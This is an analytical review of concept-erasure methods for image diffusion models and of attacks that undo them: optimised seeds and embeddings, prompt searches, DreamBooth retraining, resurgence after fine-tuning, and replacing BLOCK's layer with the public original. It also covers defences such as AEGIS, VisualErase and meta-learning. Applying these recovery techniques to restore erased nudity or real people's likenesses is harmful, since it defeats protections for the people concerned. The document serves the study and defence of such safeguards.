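A generated picture depends on its starting noise as well as its prompt. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for starting latents, or seeds, from which an edited model reproduces a given picture of the target. They tested nine erasure methods in Stable Diffusion 1.4, including ESD, UCE, concept ablation and Forget-Me-Not, though not every method on every target. The six targets were nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench (a fish).

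They argue that a model has forgotten a concept only if no likely seed leads to a good picture of it. To measure how likely a seed z is, they use its negative log-likelihood under the random noise from which generation normally starts:

−log p(z) = ½‖z‖² + (d/2) log 2π

Here d, the number of entries in the latent, is 16,384. A higher score means a less likely seed. The scores of ordinary random seeds average about 23,250, with a standard deviation of about 91.

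All nine methods left seeds that reproduced pictures of the target. Most reproductions were close, with a typical error of at most about 6% of the full brightness range. After a method called EraseDiff erased nudity, the seeds for nude pictures averaged about 24,400, while those for everyday photographs from MS-COCO averaged 24,900. Lower values mean more likely pictures, so by this measure the nude pictures were more likely than the everyday photographs.

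Rusanovsky and colleagues summarise such comparisons as a ratio, in which the distance from random noise for pictures of the erased concept is divided by the distance for everyday photographs. A ratio near 1 means those pictures are about as likely as ordinary ones. The largest ratio was 2.49, for ESD and parachutes, compared with 43 in their illustration of successful erasure. Their illustrations match a ratio of squared distances, so 2.49 seems to mean that the parachute seeds were about 1.6 times as far from random noise as the seeds for ordinary photographs.

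However, "likely" is relative here. In the nudity example, both averages are more than 12 standard deviations above the average for random noise, so ordinary sampling would practically never produce a typical seed of either kind. The study shows that a deliberate search can find these seeds, but not that users would find them by chance.

Blocking individual seeds wouldn't help much, because many different seeds can produce nearly the same picture. In one example, the alternative seeds were on average 152 units from the first one found, while two unrelated random seeds are typically about 181 units apart.

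A more basic difficulty is that a seed can contain the picture itself. The seed and the picture's latent have the same number of values, so a model may rebuild the picture without having learned what it shows. Rusanovsky and colleagues tested this by cutting a picture of a church into small squares and shuffling them. A model with churches erased still roughly reproduced the scrambled picture, although the typical error rose to about 18% and the seed was less likely than the one for the original picture.

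They take the poorer result as evidence that their measure is meaningful, but a comparison with a model never trained on images of churches would be more convincing. A seed calculated from a private person's photograph might reproduce that photograph even in a model never trained on images of that person. Their suggestion that complete erasure may be impossible therefore depends on counting any such reproduction as memory.

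### Comparing words, embeddings and noise

In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of input on the same targets. They used ESD, UCE and Receler to erase ten kinds of animal and vehicle from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then counted how often an object detector found the target. For embeddings and starting noise, they considered both a tester who has the edited weights and one who has only the original model and transfers what they find there to the edited one.

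With ordinary prompts, the detector found the target in 96.1% of pictures from the unedited model. The table gives the rates after editing. The last two rows use an empty prompt and starting noise calculated from a picture of the target.

| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial prompt | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Learned embedding, edited weights available | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
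| Learned embedding, original model only | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Calculated noise, edited weights available | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
| Calculated noise, original model only | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |

Receler trains against adversarial prompts, which protected it well against unusual wording, less well against learned embeddings, and hardly at all against calculated noise. Resistance to one kind of input therefore doesn't reliably predict resistance to others.

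With calculated noise, recovery was highest when the prompt was empty. Naming the target lowered recovery, but it stayed above 50% for all three methods when the edited weights were available. The avoidance account predicts this pattern, because edits that act mainly through the target's name have less effect when the name is missing. UCE's 95.2% recovery rate with noise from the original model suggests that UCE hardly changes the model's behaviour for an empty prompt.

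The noise results have the same weakness as the seed study, because the starting noise can contain most of the picture. The results for learned embeddings are stronger evidence that the models kept the targets, because an embedding of 768 numbers can hold much less of a picture's detail, and more of that detail has to come from what the model has learned.

Access to the edited weights made a large difference for embeddings. Without it, the rate for ESD fell from 91.1% to 41.2%, although a variation on the test raised it to 74.0%. Users of a hosted service that accepts only text cannot supply embeddings or noise directly. But many services also edit uploaded pictures, and some editing tools convert the picture into starting noise.

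Weng and colleagues propose a countermeasure, IRECE, which uses attention maps at one denoising step to find where the target is forming and replaces that part of the latent with new noise. In the hardest test, which used calculated noise, the edited weights and an empty prompt, IRECE lowered the rate to 35.1% for ESD, 54.4% for UCE and 42.2% for Receler. The rest of the picture mostly stayed the same. For a person, the method would have to find the face and draw a different one in its place, and the experiments with animals and vehicles don't show whether it can.

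A model that passes all these tests may still contain the target, because another input might make the model generate it. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) argues that studies of recovery have focused too much on prompts, and tests edited models by changing their weights instead.

### An edit can reveal who was erased

Publishing an edited model can create a separate privacy problem. Most edited models start from a public one, so anyone can compare the two sets of weights. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, October 2026) showed that this comparison can reveal which concepts a provider erased and how many. The method requires no knowledge of how the concepts were erased and no generated pictures. In tests with objects, it recovered the complete list almost every time, across several image and video models and more than a dozen erasure methods.

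Deng and colleagues give the example of a provider that erases certain people from a model to protect their privacy. The original model can draw thousands of people, so its abilities don't show who asked for protection, but the edited weights might. Someone could then focus on restoring the model's ability to draw those people, or simply learn that they had asked for protection.

Precise editing may make this harder to avoid, because an edit that changes only one name leaves a difference in the weights specific to that name. But the comparison needs a list of candidates that includes the target, which is easier to compile for celebrities than for private individuals. The main experiments used objects, so it is less certain how well the comparison would separate two people with similar names.

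An edit might disclose the names of the people it is meant to protect, mainly when the edited weights are public and outsiders can compare them with the original. Outsiders can't make this comparison if the provider keeps the edited weights or steering vectors on its own servers. A provider that publishes the weights has to weigh the protection an edit offers against the risk of disclosure.

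## Fine-tuning, relearning and edits built to last

Anyone who can change an edited model's weights can also train it further. They may train it on pictures of the erased person to bring that person back, or they may train it on other pictures for an ordinary purpose, such as adding new faces, and bring the erased person back by accident. The two cases need separate tests, because a model can learn Brad Pitt's face from pictures of him but not from pictures of other people.

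### Retraining on the target

*Erased or Dormant?* measured how easily deliberate training restores an erased target. It used ESD and UCE to erase ten kinds of object, such as churches and parachutes, and the styles of five painters from Stable Diffusion 1.4, but no people. It then tested two ways of restoring the targets. One was DreamBooth, with 500 training steps on a small set of pictures of the target. The other reversed ESD's training for about 200 steps, so that the name strengthened the target instead of weakening it. In a timing test with one object, each method took less than seven minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

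The table gives the average share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the object.

| Edit | Unedited model | After the edit | After reversed ESD | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

Results vary widely between objects, which the averages don't show. After a UCE edit, DreamBooth raised recognition of chain saws from 0% to 98.5%, well above the unedited model's 77.3%, but lowered recognition of golf balls from 68.5% to 15%. The result therefore depends partly on how well the DreamBooth training worked, so a low figure isn't evidence that the edit removed the concept.

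The paper argues that if a small change to the weights can bring a target back, the edit only suppressed it. But personalisation also needs only a small change to teach a model a new person, so the same test would imply that every image model already contains everyone it could be taught to produce.

The results also suggest that the training supplied some of what came back. After ESD had erased the five styles, DreamBooth raised the average similarity to the style's description to 0.67, three times the unedited model's 0.22 and so more than the edit could have hidden. In the reversed ESD training, the edited model may have relearned the target from the original, unedited model, which could still draw it. The paper's notation suggests that the original model provides the training signal.

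### The missing comparison

The definition of removal compares how fast the edited model learns the person with how fast a model trained without them does. Suppose an edited model needs 40 training steps to draw Brad Pitt with a given ArcFace similarity to his photographs, and an otherwise identical model that never saw him needs 200. The edited model must have kept something that let it learn him in 160 fewer steps. If both need 200 steps, the edit has come close to removal, even though both models can draw Pitt after the training.

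*Erased or Dormant?* doesn't make this comparison. The best examples come from work on language models. Lee and colleagues compared how fast edited and English-only models learned Korean, and Deeb and Roger ran their attack on a model that had never seen the invented birth years. In work on image models, Pham and colleagues trained a small model without the digit zero, but they used it to check a search over inputs, not to measure relearning.

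Training a second model from scratch would be expensive. Researchers could instead teach the edited model some strangers, such as people who became famous only after its training data was collected. They could use the same number of pictures and training steps for each erased celebrity and each stranger, and give everyone a new made-up name so that associations with the celebrities' real names don't help. Each group would need many people because some faces are easier to learn than others. If the edited model learned the erased celebrities faster than the strangers, that would be good evidence that it had kept part of the celebrities' likenesses. Running the same test on celebrities who were never erased would show how large this advantage can be.

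### When training on other people brings someone back

Training on pictures that don't show the target avoids most of this problem. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) use the term "concept resurgence" for a target's return after such training. They used seven methods to erase 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned each edited model for 1,000 steps on 250 generated pictures of ten other celebrities, including Elizabeth Taylor and George Takei. The table gives the share of pictures in which GIPHY's detector recognised the erased person.

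| Method | After the edit | After fine-tuning on other celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| SDD | 55.6% | 96.5% |
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% |
| SHS | 7.5% | 89.3% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% |

SDD resembles ESD but trains the model towards its prediction for an empty prompt, and SalUn and SHS first select the weights that matter most for the target. SDD and SalUn hadn't erased the celebrities well to begin with, so the results for ESD, SHS and EraseDiff are more informative.

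This is strong evidence of suppression in tests on real people. A model that had never learned these 100 faces couldn't draw them after seeing ten others, so the likenesses must still have been in the edited models, at least for every method with a large increase. This study doesn't include a never-trained model either, but here the conclusion hardly depends on one.

How often resurgence would happen in practice is less certain, because the fine-tuning pictures were closely related to the test. They all showed celebrities, and their captions used forms such as "A portrait of [name]", which also appeared in the test prompts. Stable Diffusion probably generated the pictures, so training on them may also have pulled the edited model back towards the original. A company that fine-tunes on photographs of its products might see less resurgence.

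The experiments with objects reduce this concern for some methods. After ESD had erased cars, ships and birds, fine-tuning on pictures of things such as trout, bees and roses raised recognition of the erased objects from 19.2% to 99.0%. For EraseDiff, recognition rose from 0.2% to 99.5%. For MACE, it went from 4.5% to 3.3%, so the erased objects did not return, although the erased celebrities did.

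Resurgence can also start early. When Suriyakumar and colleagues erased ten celebrities with MACE, 20 fine-tuning steps brought some of them back. Erasing more people at once made resurgence clearly worse for ESD but not for the other six methods.

Erased objects sometimes returned when the prompt asked for something else. In one example, MACE had erased cars from a model, but after fine-tuning the model drew a car when the prompt asked for an airplane. This happened in less than 1% of 2,000 prompts for every method. The equivalent for people would be a prompt for one actor that produces the face of an erased actor, but the study measured this only for objects.

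### Why UCE's targets stayed away

UCE's resistance is surprising, since other tests recover its targets easily. Damage to the model could be part of the reason. Erasing 100 celebrities with UCE damages a model badly, and a model that can barely draw anyone will not recover the erased people. But when Suriyakumar and colleagues erased only five or ten celebrities, which does much less damage, recognition still stayed below 1% after they trained all the weights.

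They suggest that UCE resists resurgence because it maps the name directly to something general, such as "a person". This seems plausible, since fine-tuning on pictures of Elizabeth Taylor should not change what the model produces for "Andrew Garfield" once that name leads to an ordinary man. MACE edits the surrounding words by formula but relies on trained LoRAs for the name itself. ESD pushes the prediction away from each celebrity. With 100 celebrities, that may produce a general tendency to avoid famous faces, which training on a few portraits of other stars could reverse.

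UCE therefore passes the resurgence test without having removed anyone. The test can show that an edit left a person in the model, but it can't confirm that the person is gone.

### A simplified explanation and its limits

Suriyakumar and colleagues also analyse a simplified model that predicts noise as Wx_t, where W is a single matrix. The noisy picture is x_t = √α_t x₀ + √(1 − α_t) ε, a mixture of a clean picture x₀ and noise ε. They represent the target by a set of directions C, and assume that erasure has left W with no output in those directions. They then derive

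‖P_C ∇L‖ ≥ 2√(1 − α_t) · √γ

where P_C ∇L is the part of the fine-tuning gradient that lies in the target's directions, and γ measures the overlap between those directions and the ones that fine-tuning uses. They conclude that any overlap makes some resurgence inevitable.

The simplified model supports a slightly weaker claim. If α_t is 0.5, the noisy value in a single direction is 0.71 times the picture's value plus 0.71 times the noise. Erasure has set the weight for this direction to zero. If the fine-tuning pictures contain nothing in this direction, training still moves the weight to 1.41, and the model then treats everything in this direction as noise and removes it. If the pictures vary in this direction with a variance of 1, the weight moves to 0.71, and the model draws something there.

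The weight therefore recovers even when no content does, and any content comes from the new pictures. This can't explain how Jennifer Aniston's face returned when a model edited with MACE was then trained on ten other people. Information about her face must have survived elsewhere in the network, which is impossible in a model with one matrix, so the measurements are better evidence than the theory.

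### Training against adversarial inputs

Several newer methods try to make erasure last by training against attempts to undo it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, use the objective

min_θ [ max_c̃ E‖ε_θ(z_t, c*) − ε_θ₀(z_t, c̃)‖² + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ₀‖² ]

Here θ stands for the edited weights and θ₀ for the original ones. The embedding c* is an adversarial input that the program keeps adjusting to bring the target back. The replacement prediction, written with c̃, has the same form as ESD's, but it steers away from an embedding that the program searches for near the centre of a group of related words, rather than from a single word. For nudity, the group includes "naked" and "erotic". For a person, it might include nicknames and film roles.

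P4D, an attack that searches for prompts, recovered nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 12.1% of attempts after erasure with AEGIS, compared with 45.8% after STEREO and 87.9% after ESD. Quality fell slightly with AEGIS, as the Fréchet distance for ordinary pictures rose from 16.7 to 17.4 and the CLIP score fell from 0.311 to 0.303. AEGIS's other targets were Van Gogh's style and churches, so its effect on faces is unknown.

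These tests search for prompts and leave the weights fixed, so they don't measure relearning. The last term of the objective may make relearning easier. It penalises distance from the original weights, and Li and colleagues apply it whenever it conflicts with erasure. At full strength, it cancels the part of each training step that would move the weights farther from their original values. This protects ordinary pictures, but it also keeps the edited model close to the original, which can draw the target.

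### Redirecting the picture

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, train on pairs of pictures instead of adversarial prompts. To erase Taylor Swift from Stable Diffusion 1.4, they took 50 pictures of her and used an image editor to replace her face with an invented one, keeping the pose, clothes and scene. The model then learns to turn a noisy version of the original picture into the edited one. The noise it should predict is

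ε_redir = (z_t − α_t z_ref) / σ_t

where z_t is the noisy latent of the original picture, z_ref the clean latent of the edited one, and α_t and σ_t the amounts of picture and noise in the mixture. (In this formula α_t multiplies the picture directly, without a square root.)

Suppose one number in the latent is 2 in the original picture and 1 in the edited one, with α_t = 0.8, σ_t = 0.6 and noise of 0.5. The noisy value is 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.9. Ordinary training would teach the model to predict 0.5, which leads back to 2. VisualErase teaches it to predict (1.9 − 0.8 × 1) / 0.6 ≈ 1.83, and removing that much noise gives (1.9 − 0.6 × 1.83) / 0.8 ≈ 1, the value in the edited picture.

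The method applies this target with the prompt and with an empty prompt, weighted equally. SPEED and push–pull training, by contrast, are designed to preserve the empty-prompt prediction. VisualErase is meant to achieve what Lu, Kriplani and colleagues call destruction, not just avoidance. A further loss keeps the model's predictions for the edited pictures unchanged. Training takes 1,000 steps and changes all the attention layers, including self-attention.

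Xiang and colleagues tried seven attacks, including searches over prompts and embeddings and one that starts from calculated noise and uses no text. The most successful recovered Taylor Swift in 8% of attempts. None of the seven recovered Van Gogh's style. The calculated-noise attack succeeded in 72% of attempts after erasure with MACE and 46% after erasure with STEREO. Erasing the style raised the Fréchet distance for ordinary captions from 14.0 to 14.7 and hardly changed the CLIP score.

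These results are among the best for any method when the weights stay fixed, but the celebrity test covers only one person. GIPHY's detector both located her face for the training pairs and scored the results, so a likeness the detector misses could have survived both steps. None of the seven attacks retrains the model. An edit that changes the empty-prompt prediction and the self-attention layers might slow relearning more than an edit to the name alone, but only a relearning test with strangers for comparison could confirm this.

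### Training against later fine-tuning

Meta-learning trains a model with its future training in mind, so it addresses relearning more directly. In general form, the objective is

min_θ L_erase(θ) + L_retain(θ) + μ L_erase(θ′),  θ′ = θ − η ∇L_tune(θ)

L_erase is low when the target doesn't appear, and L_retain is low when other pictures stay the same. At each step, the program simulates fine-tuning, which turns the weights θ into θ′, and checks whether the target is still absent. η is the size of the simulated step, and μ sets how much that check counts.

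Suppose one edit has an erasure loss of 0.1 at first and 0.9 after the simulated fine-tuning, while another has 0.2 at first and 0.3 afterwards. Ordinary erasure selects the first edit because its initial loss is lower. With μ = 1, the total loss is 1.0 for the first edit and 0.5 for the second, so meta-learning selects the second, which is slightly weaker at first but lasts through fine-tuning.

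The choice of L_tune determines what the method defends against. Meta-unlearning simulates training on the target itself, as in the DreamBooth experiments. Some versions also tie the target to related knowledge, so that relearning Brad Pitt would degrade the model's pictures of other men. Resilient unlearning simulates ordinary fine-tuning on other pictures, the situation Suriyakumar and colleagues studied. Its aim, preventing resurgence, is more modest because the fine-tuning pictures contain no information about the target.

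Both approaches can prepare a model only for training that resembles the simulation. Simulating 1,000 fine-tuning steps before every update would take too much computation, so the program has to simulate a few steps or use an approximation. Someone who trains for longer, at a different learning rate or on different layers may still succeed.

Meta-learning also complicates the evidence for removal, because an edit could make a face hard to relearn without removing the information about it from the weights. The edited model might then learn Brad Pitt more slowly than a model never trained on images of him, yet still generate him from an optimised embedding. Slow relearning is convincing evidence of removal only if the model also passes the tests with fixed weights.

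### BLOCK: editing a layer that every prompt passes through

In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) object that users can detach add-ons such as SAeUron's sparse autoencoder. Their method, BLOCK, instead replaces a layer that the model can't work without. In newer image models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, this small layer converts the text encoder's output into the form that the rest of the network uses. The replacement is a transcoder, which works like a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce the layer's output from its input, with only 32 features active at a time.

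To erase a target, BLOCK finds the features that are active for the words of its name. It then changes their columns in the decoder matrix W_dec so that the name gives the same output as an empty text:

new column i = ( z_∅ / z_target ) · column π(i)

where π(i) is the feature of the empty text paired with feature i, z_∅ is that feature's strength for the empty text, and z_target is the strength of feature i for the target. Suppose feature i has a strength of 4 for the target, and its partner has a strength of 2 for the empty text and the column (1, 3). The new column is 2/4 × (1, 3) = (0.5, 1.5). Multiplied by 4, it gives (2, 6), exactly what the partner contributes for the empty text.

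In both models, the summary of the whole prompt reaches the network through a different small layer, and Kumar and colleagues found they had to replace that layer too.

The main tests of BLOCK involve objects and styles. In Flux, the share of pictures in which a vision-language model recognised the erased object fell from 95.3% to 6.8% with BLOCK, compared with 12.6% for UCE. The vision-language model still recognised other objects in 96.6% of pictures. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, BLOCK left the erased object recognisable in 32.0% of pictures, twice as many as UCE. The results for styles in Flux are harder to interpret, because the unedited model produced a recognisable version of the requested style in only 31.8% of pictures. BLOCK reduced this to 11.4%, while UCE had no effect, at 32.6%.

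BLOCK also lowered the number of exposed body parts in Flux's images from 605 to 153 on the usual nudity prompts, while Fréchet distance rose from 21.3 to 22.8. Preparing the transcoder for Flux takes about 90 minutes. Each further target takes about a second, and each picture takes 0.4 seconds longer to generate.

The method might be less precise with people. It redirects every feature that is active for the target's words, including those shared with other names, and has no step to protect people the model should still produce. Erasing "Brad Pitt" could therefore affect pictures of other people called Brad. When Kumar and colleagues trained the transcoder on prompts for five styles in Stable Diffusion 3.5, the method erased those styles in 71.2% of pictures and five styles missing from the training prompts in 52.6%. Most private individuals' names would also be missing from the training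 prompts, so they might be harder to erase.

### Does BLOCK persist under full access?

Kumar and colleagues describe BLOCK's edit as persistent even when users have all the model's files. This is true in the sense that deleting BLOCK's transcoder leaves a model that can't process prompts, while deleting SAeUron's autoencoder restores the original model. But a user could replace the transcoder with the original layers, which are public for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux. BLOCK doesn't change the rest of the network, so this would restore the unedited model exactly, without any training.

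Persistence matters more if a provider releases only the edited version, because users would have no original layer to copy and would have to retrain the edited one. The rest of the network would probably make retraining easier, since it still responds to the layer's old output for the name. Training would only have to reconnect the name to that output rather than teach the model a face. Users with the files could also bypass the layer and search directly for an output that produces the person, much as others have searched for text embeddings.

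Kumar and colleagues found that BLOCK resisted prompt-search attacks better than UCE. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the P4D attack succeeded in 35.6% of attempts against BLOCK, 41.2% against UCE and 67.3% against the unedited model. These attacks don't replace or retrain any part of the model. BLOCK leaves every weight that generates the image unchanged, so it suppresses a target without removing it.

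### Hosted and public models

Users of a hosted model can't retrain it or exchange its layers, so deliberate relearning is mainly a problem for public weights. Resurgence affects hosted models too. A provider that improves its own model after erasing someone may bring them back, and so may a service that lets customers personalise an edited model with their own pictures. To reduce this risk, the provider can fine-tune first and erase afterwards, or repeat the edit after each update. Repeating the edit takes little compute for methods that use a formula, such as SPEED. Retesting the model with the names of everyone it is supposed to block would catch most failures before users see them.

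Developers who publish weights lose this option once people have downloaded the files. Someone who fine-tunes the model to add an art style may unknowingly restore erased celebrities, and may not know who was erased. Suriyakumar and colleagues ask whether the developer has a duty to erase people permanently or responsibility passes to whoever fine-tunes the model. If ordinary fine-tuning can reverse an edit, the developer can at least say so when releasing the model and report how well the edit held up after typical fine-tuning.

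Personalisation can add anyone to a public model, so a realistic goal is that erased people don't come back by accident, and that bringing one back takes as much work as teaching the model a new person. Resilient unlearning is meant to achieve the first part. Nobody has yet shown the second for a real person's face in an image model, because the relearning studies don't compare erased people with people the model never learned.
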